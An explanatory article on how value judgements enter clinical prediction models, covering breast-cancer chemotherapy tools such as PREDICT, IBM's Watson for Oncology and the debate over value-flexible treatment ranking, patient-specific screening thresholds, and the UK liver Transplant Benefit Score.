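# Whose values clinical AI encodes, and whether its treatment advice can be explained to patients

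## Where value judgements enter a clinical model, and what patients might be told

A clinical model is any formula or AI system that turns facts about a patient into a prediction, ranking or recommendation for use in care. The simplest are equations with a few inputs, such as the one laboratories use to estimate kidney function from a blood test. The most complex are language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language. Clinicians consult clinical models when deciding who should have a drug, scan or operation, and health services use them to ration scarce resources.

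Medical decision analysis, which dates from the 1950s, separates the probability of each result from its utility, meaning how good or bad that result would be for someone. Evidence bears on the probability, but the utility is a value judgement, so people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that such judgements enter at every stage of building and using a model, in the kidney equation as much as in a language model.

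### An invented model: should this patient have chemotherapy?

Suppose a hospital builds a model to advise women who have had surgery for early breast cancer. Some of them would benefit from adjuvant chemotherapy, a course of drugs given after the operation to lower the risk that the cancer returns. The drugs can cause nausea, hair loss and fatigue. For one patient, a woman of 68 with heart disease, the model estimates a 76% chance of being alive in ten years without chemotherapy and an 80% chance with it. The screen shows "chemotherapy recommended". That recommendation depends on seven choices, each of which another competent team could have made differently without getting any facts wrong.

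| Choice | What this team settled on | What another team might have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Being alive | Being alive with no return of the cancer |
| Period | Ten years | Five years, or fifteen |
| Proxy | Hospital admissions, in place of how ill the drugs make women feel | Patients' own symptom diaries |
| Attributes | Age, tumour size, tumour grade, affected lymph nodes | The same, plus other illnesses or postcode |
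| Threshold | Recommend at a gain of three points or more | One point, five points, or the patient's own figure |
| Training examples | Past patients with complete records | A sample that includes patients with patchy records |
| Labels | The hospital's oncologists decide which admissions the drugs caused | Patients or an outside panel decide |

PREDICT Breast, online since 2011, is a real model similar to this one. It estimates how much chemotherapy and other treatments would improve a woman's survival. Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah (2024), in *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model*, rebuilt it to predict deaths at five, ten and fifteen years. They accepted that recurrence may matter to some patients but left it out because the English registry data did not include it, so the available data helped determine which outcome the model uses to judge treatments.

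Patients and professionals may rank outcomes differently. *Preferences of Canadian Patients and Physicians for Treatment* describes an earlier study of metastatic breast cancer (cancer that has spread), in which patients preferred treatments that controlled the disease for longer, even if they lived no longer. Longer disease control alone did not sway the oncologists and nurses. Women with early cancer may have different preferences, but a modelling team that counts only survival has adopted the professionals' priorities over those of the patients in that study, probably without noticing.

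A team that wants to count both length and quality of life can use the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which weights each year from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). Four years at a weight of 0.75 come to 4 × 0.75 = 3 QALYs. The weight expresses a value judgement, and researchers get weights by asking people. In the time trade-off, a person who finds ten years with severe fatigue and seven healthy years equally good gives life with that fatigue a weight of 0.7. In the standard gamble, she compares living in the worse state for certain with a gamble that offers full health with probability *p* and death otherwise. The weight is the *p* at which she has no preference. Questioning every patient takes too long, so analysts commonly use averages from population surveys, though Yu and colleagues note that the average may differ from an individual patient's own weight.

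The period matters because side effects come mostly during treatment and soon after it, while the survival gain builds up over years. If the invented model put the gain at two points after five years and four points after ten, the same woman would fall below the three-point threshold at five years but exceed it at ten. Jansen, Kievit and colleagues (2001), in *Patients' preferences for adjuvant chemotherapy in early-stage breast cancer*, used five years because the main effect on recurrence shows by then. That is a sound reason to use five years when studying recurrence, but no trial could settle how much a woman of 68 should care about being alive nine years later.

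Hospital admissions are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. They capture dangerous infections but miss weeks of nausea at home, so the model will understate the harm for a patient who dreads nausea more than infection. A proxy can also work less well for some groups than others. *Ethics of AI in Medicine (2024)* describes how a model that used past spending to measure need passed over Black patients for extra care.

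Leaving an attribute out of a model is as much a choice as including it. PREDICT has no input for a patient's other illnesses, again because the registry did not supply them. Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues (2026), in *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer*, checked the current version against the records of 11,041 Dutch women aged 70 or over. The model overestimated five-year survival by 7.2 percentage points overall. The error was 0.9 points among women with no other recorded illness and 34.2 points among those with five or more, though there were only 97 women in the latter group. Overestimating survival can inflate the apparent benefit of treatment, so a model that omits the 68-year-old's heart disease may lead her to take drugs she will not live long enough to benefit from.

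Adding an attribute can also do harm. Bak, Hartman and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, imagine a model of quality of life after a stroke. Postcode would make it more accurate, because people in poorer neighbourhoods fare worse. A health service could use that model to send more help to those neighbourhoods, or to decide that treating their residents is poor value for money, which would penalise people for bad housing. The model is equally accurate in both uses, so developers cannot decide whether to include postcode on accuracy alone.

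The value judgement is easiest to see in the threshold. The University of Cambridge's *PREDICT*, an account of the tool's influence, traces the local cut-offs to a 2004 guideline: no chemotherapy for a survival gain under 3%, a discussion with the patient between 3% and 5%, and a recommendation above 5%. (Under that rule the woman of 68 would get a discussion.) The 3% figure came from doctors' opinion of what is worthwhile. The guideline cites the drugs' serious adverse effects and adds that "many physicians consider a cut-off of an additional 3%" enough to justify treatment.

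Patients differ widely in how much benefit they want from chemotherapy before they would accept it. Jansen and colleagues asked 76 Dutch women what improvement in their chance of five years free of cancer would make it acceptable. Among the 38 who were having chemotherapy, the median was one percentage point, and 39% would have accepted it for no benefit at all. Among the 38 who were not, the median was 12 to 15 points, and about a third would have refused it at every benefit offered. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers suspect that many women were defending a decision they had already made, which would exaggerate the gap. But *Adjuvant Systemic Therapy in Older Breast Cancer Women* reports a systematic review that also found wide variation. A 1% improvement in the chance of survival or cure was enough for half of women and 5% was enough for 72%, so more than a quarter wanted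 a larger gain than the one at which Cambridge recommends treatment.

Better statistics will not close that gap. When Grootes and colleagues fitted PREDICT to newer patients, whose survival had improved, 38% of the women in one region whom the old version had classed as medium or high risk dropped to low risk. The new data corrected the predictions but could not correct the 3% threshold, because the threshold is not a prediction. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) explains that a threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, and that a statistician who minimises the number of errors has assumed that a missed cancer and a needless intervention are equally bad. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose the threshold beforehand with clinicians and groups of patients, and warns that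 a single threshold is unlikely to suit everybody.

The remaining sources of value judgements are the examples a model learns from and the people who label them. Of 372,110 English cases available for the PREDICT update, only 44% had complete data. Such gaps matter most when they affect some social groups more than others. The model behind DermAssist, Google's app for skin conditions, learned from 16,530 samples, of which 46 showed the darkest skin type. Language models also reflect their labellers' preferences. Yu and colleagues describe how about 40 contractors wrote sample answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and ranked its outputs. It was then trained further to give the kind of answer they had ranked highly. None of this requires bad faith. Even scrupulous oncologists labelling admissions in the invented hospital would have to decide whether a fall at home in the third week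 of treatment counts.

### Predicting and recommending

Without the threshold and the word "recommended", the hospital's model would give only two predictions, 76% without the drugs and 80% with them. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) describe three options for software that estimates the probability of cancer from a scan. The software can show the probability, show only the advice produced by a fixed threshold, or combine the probability with the patient's own attitude to risk. They reject the fixed threshold because patients differ in how they regard missed cancers and false alarms. Most of the American patient advocates they surveyed disliked the idea of software hiding uncertainty from them. A probability alone leaves more work to the clinician, and Wynants and colleagues accept that risk groups tied to an action are better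 for emergency staff, who have little time to deliberate.

Unlike a model that only predicts, a model that ranks treatments needs a measure of which result is better. But prediction also involves value judgements. The figure of 80% depends on the choices of outcome, period, attributes and training examples, and the proxy and the labels shape whatever the model predicts about side effects. Bak and colleagues note that two developers working from the same database will produce different models, because they will differ over questions such as whether to tolerate more missed cases or more false alarms. These decisions are seldom visible at the bedside, where people tend to take a percentage for a plain measurement.

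### Doctors, patients and the four principles

Medical ethicists commonly sort the considerations under four principles, which the Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* also invokes. They are autonomy (respecting the patient's own decisions), beneficence (doing her good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm to her) and justice (treating patients fairly and sharing resources fairly). The framework does not rank them. For the woman of 68, the four-point gain falls under beneficence and the side effects fall under nonmaleficence, and her oncologist cannot tell from the principles alone which should prevail.

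Much then depends on who does the weighing. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines paternalism as acting in someone's best interests against her expressed preference. Soft paternalism applies to patients who lack sufficient capacity or information, while hard paternalism overrides a competent, informed patient. In 1992 Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the doctor-patient relationship. The paternalistic doctor decides for the patient's benefit. The informative doctor supplies facts and leaves the patient to apply her values. The interpretive doctor helps her work out what her values are, and the deliberative doctor discusses with her which health-related values are most worth pursuing.

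In shared decision making, now the usual ideal, clinician and patient choose together, combining medical evidence with the patient's values. Writers disagree about which of the Emanuels' models it fits. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* equates it with the informative model, but Bak and colleagues stress that patients often struggle to express their values and need help working them out, which is closer to the interpretive model.

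The informative model has a well-known weakness, which the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe reviews in *What is Clinical Medicine?* on the Blog of the APA. Doctors cannot remove value judgements from the facts they present, and patients do not always arrive with settled values. Clinical models make the first problem worse. An oncologist who reads out "80% with chemotherapy" may sincerely believe she is passing on a fact, but the number depends on somebody's choice of outcome, period and attributes. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses "machine paternalism" to describe systems in which the developers' values displace the patient's. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments by length of life, and suggests that doctors learn what a system aims at and tell their patients.

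### Four things a patient might be told

"Telling the patient" can mean several things, and the oncologist could do any one of them without the others.

She could tell the woman that AI was used. *Transforming clinical reasoning* calls for clear policies on when and how clinicians should disclose the use of AI, and on any right to opt out. Bak and colleagues leave open whether a prediction model should be a routine part of care or an optional step that needs consent. They add that asking for consent could shift the burden of a hard decision onto the patient.

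She could describe in general how the model works, including its inputs, its outputs and the patients whose data it was trained on. This is easiest with an interpretable model, which a person can understand from its structure. PREDICT comes fairly close, since Grootes and colleagues report the weight of each attribute. A large language model is a black box by comparison. GPT-3, an older model, has 175 billion parameters, and nobody can trace how it gets from a question to an answer.

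She could explain why the model gave this output for this patient, for instance by saying that three affected lymph nodes raised the predicted risk the most. With a black box, she would need a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model gives its output. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, in *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, give the example of a saliency map, which marks the areas of a scan that contributed to the result.

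Or she could say why chemotherapy is right for this woman, given the trial results, the state of her heart and how she feels about six months of treatment for a four-point gain. That would be a justification, which gives the patient reasons she can scrutinise for why a treatment fits the evidence and her values. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* holds that justification matters more to patients than any explanation of how the model works. To justify a treatment, the oncologist has to know which values the model already contains. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announces a proposal, led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, for labels that would display those values.

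Some ethicists would add a fifth principle, explicability, to the four. Under it, people should be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is accountable for it.

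## Watson for Oncology and the call for treatment advice that adapts to the patient

In the 2010s IBM built Watson for Oncology, a clinical model that took in a cancer patient's details and gave her doctor a ranked list of treatments. Hospitals in several countries tried it, and philosophers have used it to debate whether such a list should change with what the patient wants.

### What the system did

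Watson took the patient's age, sex, type and stage of cancer, family history, test results and other illnesses from her medical record. The doctor checked these details and filled in any gaps. Watson then sorted treatments into three coloured groups: green for recommended, amber for consideration and red for not recommended. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains that strong evidence supported the recommended treatments, and that those for consideration were possible alternatives. A treatment was not recommended if the patient had a specific reason to avoid it or strong evidence counted against it.

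Watson for Oncology's treatment advice came largely from one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, although IBM's marketing emphasized the more than 300 medical journals and 200 textbooks available to the system. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT that appears in Scientific American, found that a couple of dozen physicians at the hospital supplied the recommendations. In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM slides, and the AI Incident Database reproduces its report on them. According to the slides, IBM's engineers and the hospital's doctors had trained Watson on a small number of "synthetic" (invented) patient cases and relied on a few specialists for each type of cancer.

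The slides also recorded "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". IBM disputed this account, replying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2018) that Watson now covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. Advisory Board (2018) reports that Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bad advice had come up in testing and had not gone to real patients.

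IBM ended the programme on 7 January 2022. *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations* (Duwe, Mercier and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes, including trouble extracting data from medical records, a poor fit outside the United States and an inability to justify its advice. Two weeks later IBM agreed to sell health data and software to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. AIwire's *IBM Sells Watson Health Assets to Francisco Partners* (2022) does not list Watson for Oncology among the products. Francisco Partners called the new company Merative, according to Imaging Technology News (2022).

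### Whose practice the system encoded

Hospitals that tried Watson usually measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice agreed with that of local specialists. *Ethics of medical AI*, by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, collects some early results. In India, agreement was 96.4% for lung cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer. In Thailand it was 83% overall and 76% for breast cancer. Some South Korean hospitals found agreement of only about 40% and did not adopt the system. The Indian researchers disclosed funding from IBM, and IBM employees co-wrote the Thai study.

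Liu and colleagues give a fuller breakdown for lung cancer. They studied 182 patients who had their first cancer treatment at the Second Xiangya Hospital in Changsha, China, between September and December 2017. Watson could not process 33 of the cases. For the other 149, a senior doctor entered the patients' details into Watson without knowing which treatments they had received, and two colleagues compared Watson's output with those treatments.

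| Watson's label for the treatment the hospital gave | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 63 | 42.3% |
| For consideration | 35 | 23.5% |
| Not recommended | 44 | 29.5% |
| Not listed | 7 | 4.7% |

The researchers counted both "recommended" and "for consideration" as agreement, as the Indian and Thai teams had done. By that measure, the hospital's choice agreed with Watson's advice for 98 of 149 patients (65.8%). If only "recommended" counts, agreement falls to 42.3%. For 44 patients, the hospital had chosen a treatment that Watson advised against.

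Most of the 51 disagreements had one of two causes. In 34 cases Watson recommended chemotherapy and radiotherapy at the same time, whereas the Changsha doctors gave one after the other because they thought their patients often could not tolerate both at once. In seven more, the doctors used icotinib or Endostar, two drugs developed in China, instead of the drugs on Watson's list. Liu and colleagues calculate that agreement would have reached 93% if Watson's recommendations had included both practices. They also mention prices, insurance, patients' preferences and drugs that were not on sale in China. One patient also had active tuberculosis. Watson's standard treatment could have spread the infection and killed the patient, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first.

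The tuberculosis case looks like a plain mistake, since Watson did not account for a fact that any oncologist would want to know. The choice of drugs reflects which drugs each country's companies make and its doctors have studied. The timing of radiotherapy is harder to classify, because it depends both on a factual belief about what patients can tolerate and on how much suffering is worth accepting for a better chance against the cancer. On all these points Watson followed a New York hospital that treats different patients and works in a different drug market. The Thai researchers likewise traced some disagreements to local oncologists' preference for guidelines from outside the United States, especially for stomach cancer.

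This evidence does not show whether Watson's advice or the local doctors' was better. Liu and colleagues report excellent outcomes from the Chinese treatments, but they did not compare them with outcomes in similar patients treated on Watson's advice. As Di Nucci and colleagues point out, there is no independent standard for the best cancer treatment in a particular case, so high agreement may only mean that Watson and the local doctors make the same errors. A system better than the doctors would have to disagree with them sometimes.

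### McDougall's argument

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, raised a problem that would remain even if every oncologist agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering.

1. The best treatment for a patient depends partly on her values. One person with a terminal illness may want more chemotherapy while another prefers palliative care, which aims at comfort, and neither need be mistaken.
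2. Watson ranks treatments by a single value, long survival, and applies it to everybody.
3. The system does not encourage doctors or patients to notice that the ranking depends on a value, so they may take it for the right answer.
4. When values are fixed and hidden, they shape the choice before the patient has said what she wants. Medicine then risks returning to paternalism, with the computer in the place of the doctor who knew best.
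5. Systems that rank treatments should therefore be value-flexible, meaning that their recommendations change with the values the patient states.

McDougall thinks the patient's values should drive the ranking of treatments. If the doctor asks what matters to the patient only after showing them the finished list, the patient has a smaller part in the decision. But she thinks the technology could also help. Many doctors fail to involve patients with or without a computer, and a system that asked for the patient's goals could prompt a conversation that might otherwise not happen. She leaves open how such a system would handle goals that change during an illness, or disagreements between doctor and patient.

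### Did Watson really rank by survival?

The second step of that argument, a factual claim about the software, needs some qualification. McDougall reports that Watson's outcome statistics were for disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning, but she describes the value behind the ranking as maximising lifespan. The two can differ, because a drug may hold the disease back without making anyone live longer. Some patients with metastatic breast cancer still want such a drug.

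Liu and colleagues report that when a doctor selected a treatment, Watson gave the rate of adverse effects as well as the survival rate, and linked each recommendation to supporting studies. McDougall mentions the same features. A doctor could use them to tell a patient how likely the green option was to cause vomiting or anaemia. But neither account describes any way for the patient to decide how much side effects should count, such as moving a treatment from green to amber because she dreaded nausea.

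If, as STAT found, specialists in New York supplied the recommendations, they presumably considered side effects as well as survival. Watson would then have encoded their unstated weighting of the two. That would make McDougall's description of the ranking too simple, but it would strengthen her worry about hidden values. A doctor can correct for a stated aim such as survival much more easily than for a compromise nobody wrote down, and links to published trials would not reveal that compromise.

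Some evidence also suggests that people took the system to be neutral. Liu and colleagues suggest that Watson could win over Chinese patients who suspect their doctors of overtreating them, because it "does not have personal preferences". Software earns nothing from an extra course of chemotherapy, but the doctors who trained Watson had preferences, and patients in Changsha had no way to find out what they were.

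### The replies

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, a reply to McDougall in the same journal, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci accuses her of confusing AI with machine learning, the narrower technique by which a program learns patterns from data. That distinction matters little here, since a printed table that ranked treatments by survival would raise the same worry. He also objects that she judges a whole technology by one version of one product. He argues that machine learning could account for very varied values, and do so better than overworked oncologists. If he is right, that is a reason to build the kind of system McDougall wants.

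Di Nucci's more serious objection is that Watson only advises, and the doctor and patient still decide. He argues that respect for autonomy requires the patient to take part in that decision, but not in producing the evidence-based advice. Doctors have always offered advice that could sway a patient, and he hopes an algorithm might be more neutral. He also suspects that adding the patient's point of view to the calculation would make the advice opaque and no longer "purely medical".

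Opacity is a fair concern, because a doctor who sees only a personalised ranking cannot tell whether a drug came top because of trial results or something the patient wrote on a form. The designers could address this by showing each treatment's predicted results next to the ranking. But no ranking of treatments is purely medical, because every ranking requires a judgement about which result is better. Di Nucci's position also seems inconsistent, because elsewhere in the article he accepts that Watson must take personal values into account.

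In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) denies that her argument was apocalyptic and repeats that these systems bring both risks and opportunities. Di Nucci later moved some way towards her position. In the chapter he wrote with Jensen and Tupasela, they accept that IBM's choice of disease-free survival turned a contested aim into the default, and they warn against choosing an aim merely because it is easy to measure. They also describe a continuum between supporting a decision and making it. If an oncologist says "It's what Watson recommends" rather than "It's what I recommend", the patient has nobody in the room to challenge.

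Whether Watson reduced patients' autonomy is partly an empirical question. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose a way to study it. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, roughly the ability to reach a decision for good reasons of one's own, and practical autonomy, the ability to act on it. How Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, for example if a green label sways a patient who would otherwise have chosen differently. How it produces its knowledge might affect practical autonomy, because a patient cannot easily pursue a treatment that the system never shows her doctor.

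Researchers who study patient decision aids, which are leaflets or programs that help people choose between treatments, measure value-congruence, or how well a patient's choice matches what she says matters to her. They could compare value-congruence between patients whose doctors used a system like Watson and patients whose doctors did not. They would need to record patients' values before anyone showed them a ranking of treatments, because many of the Dutch women whom Jansen and colleagues questioned about chemotherapy seemed to be defending a decision they had already made. Even a good match might not satisfy some philosophers, who argue that a patient also needs reasons for the advice.

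### Setting the threshold by the patient's own values

A value-flexible version of Watson would need to know how each patient weighs survival against nausea, fatigue, time in hospital and much else. Cancer screening is simpler. A model estimates the probability of cancer from a mammogram, and somebody must decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, typically a biopsy. The only possible errors are missing a cancer and recalling a woman who does not have one.

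Birch, Creel, Jha and Plutynski object to fixed thresholds in diagnostic software and want the patient's attitude to these two errors to affect the decision. Even if the software tailored its recommendation to the patient, they would let a clinician accept or overturn it, because most of the patient advocates they surveyed were comfortable with AI only alongside a human reader.

The link between a threshold and a patient's values is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of cancer, *M* the harm of a missed cancer and *F* the harm of a false alarm, each compared with making the right decision. Recalling the woman does harm only if she has no cancer, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Leaving her alone does harm only if she has cancer, so the expected harm is *p* × *M*. Recall is better whenever *p* × *M* is the larger figure. At the threshold *t* the two are equal, which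 gives:

*M* / *F* = (1 − *t*) / *t*

At a threshold of 10%, a missed cancer counts as 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as bad as a false alarm. At 25% it counts as 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 times as bad, and at 50% the two errors count equally.

Suppose two women, Maria and Joan, each have a 15% probability of cancer. Maria's sister died of a cancer that doctors found late, and Maria thinks missing a cancer would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. Joan has had a painful biopsy that found nothing, and she thinks missing a cancer would be three times as bad. In the table, a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, and the figures for each woman are based on 100 women like her, of whom 15 have cancer and 85 do not.

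| | Maria | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a missed cancer | 9 units | 3 units |
| Her threshold | 10% | 25% |
| Total harm from recalling all 100 | 85 × 1 = 85 | 85 × 1 = 85 |
| Total harm from recalling none | 15 × 9 = 135 | 15 × 3 = 45 |
| Better advice | Recall | No recall |

The model gives both women the same accurate estimate, but they should get different advice. A fixed threshold of 10% would send Joan for tests she doesn't think are worthwhile, and one of 25% would deny Maria tests she considers worthwhile.

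The formula also shows that some ordinary-looking thresholds imply strange values. Birch and colleagues use 70% to illustrate a threshold built into software, which would make a false alarm more than twice as bad as a missed cancer. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article about the proposal, suggests 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment. At 90%, a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed cancer, and few patients would agree to that if it were put to them that way.

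The formula uses average harm, but some people want extra protection against the worst result. Birch and colleagues suggest that software could use a measure that allows for this. The harm of a missed case also depends on what doctors could have done about it. The review *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites an ovarian cancer trial in which detecting a rise in the blood marker CA-125 earlier led to earlier chemotherapy but did not improve overall survival. A patient who insists on a very low threshold may be overestimating what early detection can do for her, so she needs the facts before anyone asks for her ratio.

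### What stands in the way

Few patients could say how many times worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Birch and colleagues propose a questionnaire like those that financial advisers use to gauge how much risk an investor will accept. One sample item asks whether the patient would rather risk surgical complications from treating a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. Maria and Joan would both say yes, which would show that each thinks a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm and so has a threshold below 50%. Their answers would not show whether they think it is three times as bad or nine. A usable questionnaire would have to ask about numbers, and small changes in wording can alter people's answers. Patients could explain their preferences to a language model in their own words, but this would help only if its advice changed with what they said.

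Patients may also lack the knowledge needed to answer the questions. Many have never heard of overdiagnosis, the discovery of a cancer that would not have caused harm. Others have no settled preference, or would rather not state one. Birch and colleagues accept that software needs a sensible default threshold for these people, and whoever chooses it makes a value judgement on their behalf.

Asking people what accuracy they expect from AI does not tell a developer how to balance missed emergencies against false alarms. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, sent questionnaires to 500 doctors and 500 members of the public in Sweden, and 45% of the doctors and 31% of the public replied. For one question, about patients with chest pain, respondents read that a nurse correctly refers 84 of every 100 emergencies and also refers 66 of every 100 people who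 do not need it. The doctors wanted an AI to catch at least 95 of the emergencies, and the public wanted all 100. Both groups also wanted no more than 50 needless referrals. Lowering a given model's threshold catches more emergencies but causes more false alarms, so changing the threshold cannot improve both figures. The respondents were therefore asking for a better model. They did not have to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed emergency, which a developer would need to know to set the threshold.

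The probability may be too uncertain for this kind of tailoring. If a model learned from a small or unrepresentative group of patients, it might have to report a range, such as 8% to 20%. The advice to Joan would stay the same, because the whole range is below her threshold of 25%. Maria's threshold of 10% falls inside the range, so the model could not give her a recommendation.

Clinicians would also have more work, since they would have to discuss the patient's values and then apply them to a number. Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, found little practical guidance on such conversations and wrote a five-part guide. It starts with questions to consider before using an AI system, moves on to what the patient understands and values, and ends with a joint choice among the options. Many of the values it lists, such as privacy and trust, bear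 on whether to use AI at all. The guide does not explain how to turn a patient's fear of a missed cancer into a threshold, and Macri and Roberts had not yet tested it in practice.

Developers would first have to make the threshold adjustable. According to the introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, they largely set the performance targets themselves, and it is often unclear how far they considered the preferences of the people who would use the system. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends that hospitals using a model record every case in which a clinician overrides it, because a pattern of overrides may reveal patients' wishes that the model leaves out.

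## Who gets a donor liver in the United Kingdom: survival counted over five years

Maria and Joan can each have their own threshold for cancer screening because neither woman's choice affects the other's care. That would not work for donor livers. Surgeons can sometimes split a liver between two people, but usually one patient gets it and the others keep waiting. A patient who could set the values behind the ranking could choose ones that put her first. Somebody therefore has to choose one set of values for the whole waiting list.

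NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, has ranked most adults on the liver waiting list since 20 March 2018 with a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that about 700 people were waiting and that 69 had died in the previous year before they could get a liver.

### How the score works

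The score estimates how many extra days a patient would live with the liver on offer. The formula subtracts her predicted survival without a transplant from her predicted survival with that liver. Both predictions stop at five years, so neither can exceed 1,826 days. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy that took effect that October, uses "utility" for survival with the liver and "need" for survival without it. Utility here measures only how long the patient would live, not how much she would value that time.

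At its launch, the formula used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. The 2025 policy lists 16 and 6. The patient facts include age, blood tests of liver and kidney function and, for people with liver cancer, the number and size of the tumours. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National liver offering roadshow presentation*, which dates from the launch, also lists the patient's gender and the donor's body mass index, but neither is among the score's inputs in the 2025 policy.

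The national scheme for offering livers covers donors who died of a brain injury. If the donor's heart stopped first, the liver goes to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose who gets it. Under the national scheme, staff first offer the liver to several priority groups, such as people whose own livers have suddenly failed. If nobody in those groups takes it, a computer chooses at random between two lists. Nine times in ten it picks the list of people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, ranked by score. Otherwise it picks the list of people with "variant syndromes", such as intractable itching, ranked by how long they have waited. If the patient's surgeon refuses the offer, it goes to the next person. Between March 2018 and September 2025, surgeons transplanted 2,389 livers into patients from the list ranked by score, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver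 Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

The predictions come from regression, a standard statistical technique, and not from machine learning. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how they used the national transplant registry to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Models of this type start with a baseline curve, which gives the share of a reference group still alive at each time, and adjust it for the individual patient:

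*S*(*t*) = *S*₀(*t*)^*r*, where *r* = exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *S*₀(*t*) is the share of the reference group alive at time *t*, each *x* is one of the patient's attributes, and each *b* is a weight that statisticians estimate from past patients. If 80% of the reference group live for a year and a patient's *r* is 2, her chance of living for a year is 0.8² = 64%. Adding up her chances of being alive on each day of the five years gives the number of days she can expect to live in that time.

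In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call the formula AI because it comes from optimising on data and is too complex for doctors or patients to follow in their heads. One reader of their essay objected to the label. Whether or not the label fits, the score is a clinical model, and its builders had to choose an outcome, a time period and a list of attributes, as the builders of a neural network would.

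### The designers' brief

In November 2013 a working group began comparing ways to offer livers to adults. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, its brief was to find the scheme that would produce "the lowest number of deaths on the transplant waiting list" and "the maximum survival from the point when a patient is registered". A year later the group recommended offering livers by transplant benefit.

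The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the health service had considered three possible goals. Under need, the liver goes to the person who would die soonest without it. Under utility, it goes to the person who would live longest with it, and under benefit to the person who would gain the most time. These goals can pick out three different people, as they do among these invented patients:

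| Patient | Days without a transplant | Days with this liver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Ben | 900 | 1,700 | 800 |
| Cara | 250 | 1,600 | 1,350 |

Ann gets the liver under the need rule, Ben under the utility rule and Cara under the benefit rule. Allen and colleagues compared the three rules by simulating who would have received livers among past registrations that they had not used to build the models. They judged each rule by deaths on the waiting list and by years of life, and chose the benefit rule.

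Those two measures involve value judgements. Counting deaths on the list treats the death of a person of 30 as no worse than the death of a person of 65. Counting years of life treats an extra year as equally good whoever gets it and however well they feel. The point from which survival is counted matters too. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes that British policy judges a scheme by survival from registration, not from the transplant. If survival were counted from the transplant, a scheme could improve its results by choosing healthier recipients and letting the sickest die on the list. Counting from registration includes those deaths.

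The brief does not mention quality of life, time already spent waiting, whether a patient's own behaviour contributed to the disease, or a five-year limit on the survival counted. A patient who lives for thirty years after registration adds more to "maximum survival" than one who lives for six, but both count the same in the score. Narayanan and colleagues quote the reason for the limit, which was that five years of data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not.

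### Patients with liver cancer

Outside researchers first showed problems with the score for patients with liver cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) report that these patients rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. They were also 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill.

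To find out why, the researchers ran the formula on the same simulated patients with chronic liver disease, first without cancer and then with it. Adding one small tumour roughly doubled a typical patient's predicted survival without a transplant, and a large tumour raised it by about half. Because the score subtracts this predicted survival, cancer lowered a patient's chance of an offer.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest how this could happen. The formula used separate models for people with and without cancer, each fitted to a different group of patients. If the cancer patients in the registry were younger or had healthier livers, they may well have survived longer on the list than the others, but that would not mean a tumour would help any particular patient. The weights within each model could look reasonable, and the fault would show only when somebody ran the same patient through both.

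The statisticians re-estimated the formula and put the new weights into use on 4 October 2022, before the finding appeared in March 2023. Narayanan and colleagues describe the revision as a correction of the bias against cancer patients. Patient groups were still asking in April 2025 whether it had worked.

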